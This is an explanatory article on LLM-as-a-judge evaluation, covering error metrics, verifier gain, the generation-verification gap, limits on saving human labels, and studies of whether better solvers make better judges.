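# Which Capabilities Make a Model a Good Judge of Other Models' Outputs

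## What a judge model does and how its skill is measured

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having one large language model (LLM) evaluate what another has written. The model that gives the verdict is the judge, and the model that wrote the text is the author. A model that answers the question itself is a solver. The same model can fill any of these roles. The practice took hold around 2023 because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which counted how many words an answer shared with a reference text, worked badly on open-ended writing.

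Judges score answers on benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. In reinforcement learning, judges supply the reward, the number a model is trained to increase. They also pick the best of several answers a model has given to the same question. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds two commercial uses: test suites that block a release when output quality drops, and live monitors that look for policy violations in deployed applications.

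### From prompt to verdict

Many judges are ordinary chat models given a particular prompt. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, cast the judge as a teacher marking a student's work. Their prompt contains the question and the student's answer. It tells the judge to consider whether the answer is accurate, soundly reasoned and to the point, and to write an analysis that ends in one word, "correct" or "incorrect". It doesn't include a reference answer for the judge to compare against. Other prompts do, and the reference answer may come from a human, another model or the judge itself.

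In pointwise judging, a model scores one answer alone. In pairwise judging, it chooses the better of two. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also describes listwise judging, in which the model judges three or more answers side by side. A well-known fault of pairwise judging is that the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. The usual remedy is to run the comparison again with the order swapped and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

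Scoring answers one at a time can hide a judge model's ability to tell them apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats. When GPT-5 scored each answer alone from 0 to 100, it gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared them directly, it called a tie in only 3.9%. Among the pairs with tied scores where the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 almost always chose a side in the direct comparison, with 78.5% accuracy. The advantage of direct comparison was less dependable in stricter tests with four candidates.

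Many judges write a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before giving a verdict. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) study such judges, which they call generative verifiers, in *Variation in Verification*. The evidence for reasoning first is mixed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions with rewards from a judge. In 12 of 16 settings, the best results came from judges that gave the verdict first and then a critique, a written account of what is wrong with the answer. The advantage was larger with the weaker of their two judges, and they suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead to a wrong verdict when the critique comes first.

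Their judges checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right drug, 3 for the right dose and −2 for an unsafe suggestion. An answer with the right drug, no dose and an unsafe suggestion earns (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. Training then compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when the judge rewards them all equally. Zhang and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 10 produced fewer such ties than true-or-false verdicts. Models trained on the scores did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the scores were not consistently more accurate, so a judge can be more useful for training without being more accurate.

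### Human preference and correctness

All of this assumes that there is a right verdict for the judge to reach. Researchers base that verdict on either what people prefer or what is objectively correct.

Human preference was the early standard for chat models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites the best-known early result, a 2023 finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. Current checks measure agreement on each criterion separately. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol matched the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of judgments, about as often as the annotators matched one another. Its mean score was 0.13 lower than theirs, but it ranked the three systems under test in the same order, since a uniformly harsh judge can still rank systems well.

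Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five judges score answers in eight Indian languages that three people had also rated. On linguistic acceptability, the judges correlated with each other as well as the people did (0.356 against 0.357), but their correlation with the people was only 58% as high as the people's correlation with each other. That figure was 66% for hallucinations (invented content) and 88% for task quality, where a rater could check whether the answer met definite constraints. Judges can share preferences that people do not have, and those preferences have less influence on scores when a rubric can be checked.

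Measuring a judge by correctness requires questions with checkable answers, such as a number, a multiple-choice option or code that must pass tests. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, scored a range of judges on both preference and correctness. For preference they used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. For correctness they used pairs of one right and one wrong answer from five benchmarks. A crude baseline that favours the longer answer matched human votes 59.8% of the time but picked the correct answer only 46% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a reward model (a model trained to output scores), matched human votes 59.1% of the time and picked the correct answer 64% of the time. The two differ by less than one point on preference but by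 18 points on correctness, and by 43 on the coding problems.

The standards diverge partly because people's overall ratings give truth a small weight. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) fitted a regression of overall scores on the errors that annotators had marked, and found that refusing to answer lowered an output's score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Raters also miss errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers rated short answers with several major factual errors almost level with short correct ones, at 955 against 963 on the Elo scale, which turns wins in paired comparisons into a rating. Expert annotators were better at finding the errors but still missed some. This problem gets worse as questions get harder, which is why *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lets style count only between answers that are equally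 correct.

Correctness may not always be the better standard. Two correct answers can differ in clarity or tone, and a judge that is expert at finding errors may not help in assessing those differences. Frick and colleagues later trained a model with each of nine reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. A reward model's accuracy on human preference predicted those votes better than its accuracy on correctness did. Correctness is still the natural standard for comparing judging with solving, because a question of preference has no correct answer for the judge to work out itself.

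### Counting a judge's errors

A judge of correctness can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and these mistakes need separate rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, or one minus the TNR. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing. Its plain accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, equals the share of answers that are correct.

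Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show what this means for a benchmark. If a share x of a model's answers is truly correct, the judge will report a share of

TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x).

The reported difference between two models is therefore (TPR − FPR) times the difference in their true shares. This multiplier equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.8 reports only 60% of any true difference. The derivation assumes that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both models' answers, which is false if the stronger model makes subtler mistakes.

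Selecting a judge by plain accuracy can lead to the wrong choice. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a rule. A judge that catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses has an accuracy of 0.85. A laxer judge that catches only 57% but clears 92% has an accuracy of 0.90, because most of the responses are harmless. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, with 0.81 for the first judge and 0.75 for the laxer one.

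Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. It takes the observed agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label, and divides by one minus that chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two judges in *Remembered as Brief* (2026) agreed on 82% of verdicts about whether a critical item was present in an answer, with a kappa of 0.63. They agreed on 81% of verdicts about a disclosure flag, but the kappa was only 0.25. The formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement on the disclosure flag, so the judges did only about 6 percentage points better than chance. However, kappa also shifts with the mix of labels, and Collot and colleagues advise against using it where the true labels are available.

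### Verifier gain

None of these figures directly gives the benefit of having the judge at all. For that one needs precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which depends on the author as well as the judge. With a for the author's accuracy,

precision = (a × TPR) / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR).

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the judge's precision minus the answering model's accuracy. If the answering model keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer, verifier gain is how much more often the accepted answer is right than a first attempt would be.

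If an author model is right 60% of the time, 600 of every 1,000 answers are correct and 400 are wrong. A strict judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 accepts 540 of the correct answers and 120 of the wrong ones. It judges 820 answers correctly, an accuracy of 0.82. Of the 660 answers it accepts, 540 are correct, so its precision is also about 0.82, a gain of 0.22 over the author's 0.60.

Out of 1,000 answers from an author model that is right 90% of the time, a lenient judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.7 accepts 855 of the 900 correct answers and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.885, higher than the strict judge's 0.82. But its precision is 855/925, or 0.92, which is only 0.02 above the author's own accuracy.

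| Judge | Author's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.625 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Accepts everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The shortfall is partly due to the strong author, since an author at 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 to gain, and partly due to the judge's leniency. With the same author, the strict judge would gain 0.06, almost three times as much as the lenient one, at a slightly lower accuracy. A judge that does nothing has the highest accuracy in the table.

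The strict judge here also has the higher balanced accuracy, but balanced accuracy cannot replace gain as a measure. A cautious judge that accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.8, the same as a generous judge that accepts every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones. With the weaker author, the cautious judge gains 0.40 and the generous judge gains 0.19. The cautious judge requires more attempts, however, because it rejects many correct answers.

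Gain can also mislead when it pools answers across questions. Suppose an author is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 30% of the time on a hard one, and a judge accepts every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one. Pooled precision is 0.9 and the author's accuracy is 0.6, so the judge shows an apparent gain of 0.3 without having improved the answer to either question. Landesberg found a similar pattern in a test on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by GPT-5's score captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have brought.

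Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each question separately. They draw 64 answers per question, keep those the judge accepts, calculate the share of these that are correct, and average that share over all questions. The pooled measure is still useful for comparing pairs of models. Lu and colleagues tested it on all 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per question. It predicted the actual improvement well, and more closely at ten attempts than at three.

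### The abilities in question

Zhou and colleagues observe that developers commonly use a strong frontier model as the judge, on the assumption that a model can judge answers to a problem as well as it can solve the problem.

Several abilities might make a model a good judge. If it can solve the problem itself, it only needs to compare the output with the right answer. Knowledge would help it spot a false statement in a fluent answer, and reasoning would help it follow an argument to the step where it fails. Instruction following would help it apply the criteria in its prompt rather than its own preferences. Calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right, would help users decide which verdicts to check again.

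The effects of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following on judging are hard to separate by observation, because a model that is better at one is usually better at the others. Any of them may appear to predict good judging when the actual cause is general capability, the overall strength that raises a model's scores on most benchmarks.

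## Theory: when checking is easier than solving, and what a weaker judge can add

A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to judge answers to it, if the answer contains something the judge can check. Factoring is a standard example. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 1,022,117 requires searching through many candidates, but anyone can confirm the answer 1,009 × 1,013 with one multiplication. Computer scientists call such easily checked evidence a certificate. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses "asymmetry of verification" for the general pattern that some tasks are much easier to check than to do.

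### Answers with and without a short proof

One example came from mathematics in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two nearby points to the same place. The conjecture was that the map also never sends two distant points to the same place.

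The AI model Claude Fable helped to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Terence Tao (2026) writes the map in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. A checker has to confirm that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere and that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the two points takes a few lines of arithmetic. The determinant takes more algebra, but it is routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle, and checks in another system, Lean, appeared on the day of the announcement.

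Finding the map was harder than checking it. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which had to vanish. Tao compares this with the 120 coefficients of a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables and concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the example. A judge with no idea how to look for such a map could still verify it. If the conjecture had been true, no single example could have settled it, and a judge would have had to follow a general proof step by step.

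Many answers have no certificate. Wei's example is the sum of two 900-digit numbers, where checking the total takes about as much work as adding the numbers again. Most bare numerical answers to word problems also take about as much work to check as to find. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it did. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of code, which may be easy to write but can require a full audit to prove that it has no security holes.

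Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* whether a perfect solver could serve as a perfect judge, and the reverse. If a question has exactly one right answer, a perfect solver is also a perfect judge, because it can solve the problem and compare its answer with the one being judged. A perfect judge can solve a problem only by testing candidates until one passes, which may take exponentially many attempts.

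Judging can be harder than solving when a question has many right answers. Suppose the task is to draw two networks of points and lines that differ in structure. A solver can draw two with different numbers of lines, but the judge has to handle any pair a solver might submit, including pairs that look different but have the same structure. Essays are similar, since the writer needs only one acceptable essay, while the judge needs to tell acceptable essays from unacceptable ones. But judging can still be easy when there are many right answers, as it is when the task is to name an odd number.

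Extra material, such as the answer keys and test suites Wei points to, can make checking easier than solving for problems where it otherwise would not be. Chandak and colleagues observe that a judge with a reference answer only has to recognise whether two answers are equivalent, which it can often do without knowing how to solve the problem.

### The generation-verification gap

Whether a given model benefits from an asymmetry is an empirical matter. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure for it, the generation-verification gap. The name suggests a model's accuracy at judging minus its accuracy at solving, but the definition is different. Let J(f) be the average score of author f's answers. Judge g then filters those answers, or gives more weight to the ones it prefers. The gap is

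gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f).

When the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is the verifier gain, calculated separately for each question and then averaged. Song and colleagues focused mostly on the case where f and g are the same model, because a model with a positive gap could in principle improve by training on the answers it accepts.

The gap can only be small when the author already scores close to perfect. The relative gap adjusts for this by dividing each question's improvement by the distance between the author's score and a perfect one. Raising accuracy on a question from 0.60 to 0.80 gives a gap of 0.20 and a relative gap of 0.5. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a gap of only 0.05 but the same relative gap.

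Their best-known claim is that the relative gap grows steadily with the computation used in pretraining, at least when the judge reasons before giving a score. They conjectured that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to the gap. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The evidence came from mathematics questions and from Qwen, Llama and Yi base models of 2023 and 2024, which lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The result describes older models, and a forecast for current ones would need new measurements.

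Another test had Qwen-2 models filter their own answers to 288 small Sudoku puzzles. Checking a finished grid is simple, yet the three smaller models gained essentially nothing from filtering. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of puzzles unaided, and filtering added 17 percentage points. A certificate is useful only to a judge that can carry out the check, and Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked in their training data but very little Sudoku.

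When solutions to a task are quick to check, a model can also learn to judge them without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Small models trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes learned to tell the two apart but not to produce valid ones.

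The other test used trivia questions, where Song and colleagues expected no gap, reasoning that a model either knows a fact or does not. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, challenge the general conclusion. They trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. They saw the same pattern in commercial models. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked whether a proposed score was right, it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time.

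The two studies probably disagree partly because their wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues created theirs by altering the basketball scores. In the trivia test, the model produced the wrong answers itself, so they were already plausible enough for it to give.

### A judge that solves the problem again

When an answer has no certificate and the judge has no reference, the obvious strategy is to solve the problem and compare answers. As a simple illustration, suppose each question has one right answer. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability p, and accepts the author's answer only if the two match.

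A correct answer passes whenever the judge is also right, so the TPR is p. A wrong answer passes only if the judge is wrong too, which has probability 1 − p, and has made the same mistake as the author. If c is the chance that the judge's wrong answer matches the author's, then

TPR = p and TNR = 1 − (1 − p)c.

The table gives four cases, with the gain for an author that is right 60% of the time.

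| p | c | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.835 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.775 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.615 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.56 | −0.04 |

Hard problems mainly lower the TPR. With c at 0.1, lowering p from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces the TPR by 40 points and the TNR by only 4, because a judge that gets the problem wrong seldom makes the same mistake as the answer's author. Shared errors lower only the TNR. The combination is much worse than either alone. In the last row, the judge accepts 35% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, so its approval is a reason to distrust an answer. The judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is one third when c is 0.5 and one eleventh when c is 0.1.

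In practice, c can be high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors. c may well be lower for open-ended questions, which allow many more wrong answers.

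Kim and colleagues also built a re-solving judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. It overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and underrated stronger ones because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong. The simple model predicts both kinds of mistake but not the full extent of the overrating. With a single value of p, the judge overrates only authors whose accuracy is below c/(1 + c), or 0.375 when c is 0.6, but Kim and colleagues' judges overrated weaker models in general. This is probably because models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes a judge less likely to be right where the author is wrong and its TNR lower than the formula gives.

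A larger discrepancy is that real judges often err by accepting wrong answers, whereas a re-solving judge, unless c is high, errs mostly by rejecting correct ones. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, cites a comparison of 12 judges with human experts on web tasks, in which the judges overestimated how often the agents had succeeded. Davidson and colleagues found a form of leniency that re-solving cannot explain. They taught models an invented fact and then trained them on a changed version of it. The models gave only the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to verify.

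We can model leniency by supposing that a judge accepts the author's answer with probability d whenever it fails to reach one of its own. If the judge reaches an answer with probability p, and is always right when it does, its TPR is p + (1 − p)d and its FPR is (1 − p)d. With d at 0.8, a fall in p from 0.7 to 0.3 lowers the TPR only from 0.94 to 0.86, but lowers the TNR from 0.76 to 0.44. Difficulty now mainly lowers the TNR, the reverse of the earlier prediction. The effect of a hard problem on each error rate therefore depends on what the judge does when it is stuck, and a high TPR on hard problems may only reflect leniency.

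### How many human labels a judge can save

The judge used to evaluate a new model is often weaker than the model. Collecting more verdicts from that judge does not remove its bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human votes on 23 pairs of systems between which people had a clear preference. For 22 of the pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku 4.5 were enough to reach the human ranking, whereas eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. Haiku 4.5's verdicts were less noisy than individual people's. But another judge, Luna, did not reliably reach the human ranking on 16 pairs at any sample size tested.

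Researchers usually correct a judge's bias by collecting some human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Their analysis centres on prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct a judge's bias. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200 answers and find 74% correct, while the judge accepts 81% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is 7 points too high on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 73%. This estimate is right on average, whatever the judge's bias, but the correction is subject to sampling noise because it uses only 200 labels. A refined version of the method gives the judge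 less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

An alternative is to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates and solve for the true score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method. Reusing old error rates is risky. When Li corrected verdicts on new versions of coding agents using error rates from the previous versions, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

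The theorem assumes that scores are binary, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased and does not use the content of the questions. The judge's accuracy, meaning how often its verdicts agree with the true scores, must be at least 50% but no higher than the share of questions the evaluated model gets right. Dorner and colleagues intend the comparison for tasks where judging and solving are about equally difficult.

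The proof has two steps. The first shows that the benefit of the verdicts depends on ρ, their correlation with the true scores. At best, they are worth multiplying the number of human labels by

1/(1 − ρ²).

Here ρ² is the share of the variation in true scores that the verdicts explain. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, shows that no other unbiased estimator does better.

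The second step shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half. In the shorter of their two arguments, Dorner and colleagues replace each verdict with r, the probability that an answer with that verdict is correct. If b is the evaluated model's accuracy, the true scores have variance b(1 − b). The average squared error of r is half its expected disagreement with the true scores. Because the judge is no more accurate than the model, that disagreement is at least 1 − b. The squared error is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by the variance shows that the verdicts leave at least 1/(2b) of the variation unexplained, which is at least half because b is at most 1. The multiplier is then at most 2b, which is below 2 for any imperfect model.

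If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, a judge that is also 90% accurate makes 100 errors, as many as the model does. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and its errors are all rejections of correct ones. Even in this best case, half of the answers it rejects are correct. The multiplier is 1.8, so about 556 labels with the judge are as useful as 1,000 without it. The strict judge from the earlier examples, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, is 88% accurate on this model and would save only 24% of the labels.

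Savings in practice are usually even smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for re-solving judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It stayed below 2, often well below, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, the multiplier with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

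Li's study applies the idea to recent judges, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and to the choice between two versions of a coding agent. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judges' verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, about as much as 10% more labels would. Successive versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the judge has little difference to detect.

The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many errors as the evaluated model, the maximum multiplier is 4, and with a tenth as many it is 20. Because of asymmetry of verification, a judge that is worse at solving the problems than the evaluated model can still have a lower error rate in judging if the answers are easy to check, and then the limit of two no longer applies.

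The theorem also applies only to measuring a model's average score. It places no such limit on filtering answers or on training a stronger model with a weaker one's labels. When the earlier re-solving judge, with p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, judges an author that is right 90% of the time, its verdicts are correct only 73% of the time and would save about 17% of the human labels. Yet more than 99% of the answers it accepts are correct, because two models that seldom make the same mistake are rarely both wrong when they agree. However, it also rejects 37% of all answers, most of which are correct.

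That result depends on the judge's errors being largely independent of the author's. Suppose the judge still solves 70% of questions overall but only 10% of those the author gets wrong, and c is 0.6. The accepted answers are then 93% correct, a gain of less than 3 percentage points over the author alone.

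## Comparisons across models: do better solvers make better judges?

If judges re-solve the problem, as in the simple model, better solvers should make better judges. To test this, researchers measure a group of models in both roles and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means there is no such trend. Most published correlations are above 0.7, but they are hard to interpret, partly because some tests involve the judge's own answer and general capability may raise both scores.

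### Judges that compare other answers with their own

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from MMLU, MATH500 (mathematics problems) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks scored by running the code). It then compared its answers with those of seven other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The prompt did not identify which model wrote each answer, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer counted towards judging accuracy.

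Across eleven models, task accuracy and judging accuracy correlated at 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Chen and colleagues concluded that better generators are generally better judges. With so few models, though, the correlations are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for MMLU runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The design also favours a high correlation. One answer in every pair is the judge's own, so solving skill affects the score before the judge has evaluated anything. Imagine a judge that always prefers its own answer. It is right whenever its own answer is the correct one of the two. If it solves a share s of the questions, the other model solves a share g, and their errors are independent, its judging accuracy is

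s(1 − g) / (s(1 − g) + g(1 − s)).

When g is one half, this simplifies to s. A group of such judges would show a correlation of 1 between solving and judging, even though none of them can evaluate anything.

The strongest model in the group, Qwen2.5-72B, came close to this extreme. When it was wrong on a MATH500 problem and the other model was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. On MMLU the figure was 73%. Weaker models tended to do this less. Qwen2.5-72B was still an accurate judge overall because it was rarely the model that was wrong. When it preferred its own answer on MATH500, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

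Bias may not be the cause, since a judge that solves the problem again would behave the same way. The correlations are good evidence that solving helps a judge when its own answer is one of the candidates, but much weaker evidence about how well it would compare two answers that other models wrote.

### JudgeBench

GPT-4o wrote all the answers in JudgeBench, so it is the only model that judges its own. Tan and colleagues had it answer exam questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning and mathematics problems from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench, each several times. They kept the questions on which GPT-4o gave at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini helped them remove answers that the automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their formatting. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and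 42 coding. Since the same model wrote both answers in each pair, differences in style are of little use to the judge.

Each judge sees a pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. A judgment counts as right if the judge chooses the correct answer both times, or chooses it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong. Tan and colleagues put the score for random guessing at 50%, but a judge that guesses independently each time chooses the correct answer both times only 25% of the time. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%. To score 50% by luck, a judge would have to guess once per pair and choose the same answer again after the swap.

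With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, which is above the lower baseline of 25%, although the paper treats it as no better than guessing. If GPT-4o recognised the correct answer in a share k of the pairs and guessed at random on the rest, it would score k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 50.9% implies that k is about 0.34.

Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves. Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy as a solver and then as a judge, in per cent.

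| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

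(The published table has Llama's solver scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round. That must be a slip, since no whole number of correct answers out of 98 gives 67.9%, and only the order shown here yields the published overall score.)

The four models rank in the same order as judges and as solvers, and Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is highly correlated with solving ability. The evidence for this is weak, because it covers only four models and Llama beats GPT-4o as a judge by a single pair, 199 to 198. Similar percentages in the two roles also don't mean similar skill, because a judge that guesses scores 25%, while a solver that guesses scores about 10% on ten-option questions and almost 0% on programming problems.

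All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, although Llama did so by only one problem, and all four solved coding problems better than they judged them. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 27 of the 42 coding problems, but as a judge it reliably chose the right program on only 11, about as many as coin flips would give. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in mathematics are easier to spot than faults in code.

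Part of the overall link between solving and judging comes from the prompt, which Tan and colleagues took from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The judge is asked to write its own answer before analysing the two candidates. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with this prompt, up from 50.9% with the simple one. A judge that writes its own answer first is close to the theoretical judge that re-solves each problem, so its score should depend on how well it solves them.

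Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o ranked first with 53.9%. The method selects questions that the answering model answers inconsistently, so that model is at a disadvantage when it judges them.

### Generation-evaluation consistency

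Both of those studies used questions with right answers. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) looked for the same link in open-ended requests, where quality is a matter of preference. They ranked a group of models as writers by how often an oracle, meaning a judge whose preferences they treat as correct, preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. They then had each model judge pairs of answers, and ranked the models as judges by their agreement with the oracle's verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa. They call the Spearman correlation between the two rankings the generation-evaluation consistency for that group of models, set of instructions and oracle. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

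With GPT-4o as the oracle and 15 models, the correlation between solving and judging ability was 0.839 on instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general user requests, 0.938 on those from WildBench, and 0.971 on those from Arena-Hard. The judges in this study gave only a verdict, without reasoning or an answer of their own, so the prompt cannot have produced the correlation in the way it may have in JudgeBench.

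The correlations for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard depend on a filter. Liu and colleagues discarded every pair on which GPT-4o's preference changed when the order was swapped, which removed 58.3% of the judging items on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. Without the filter, the correlations were lower, at 0.743 and 0.793 respectively. Dropping these items is reasonable because they have no reliable label, but it also removes pairs of nearly equal quality, which a judge has to evaluate in practice. The filtered correlations therefore describe agreement on clear-cut cases.

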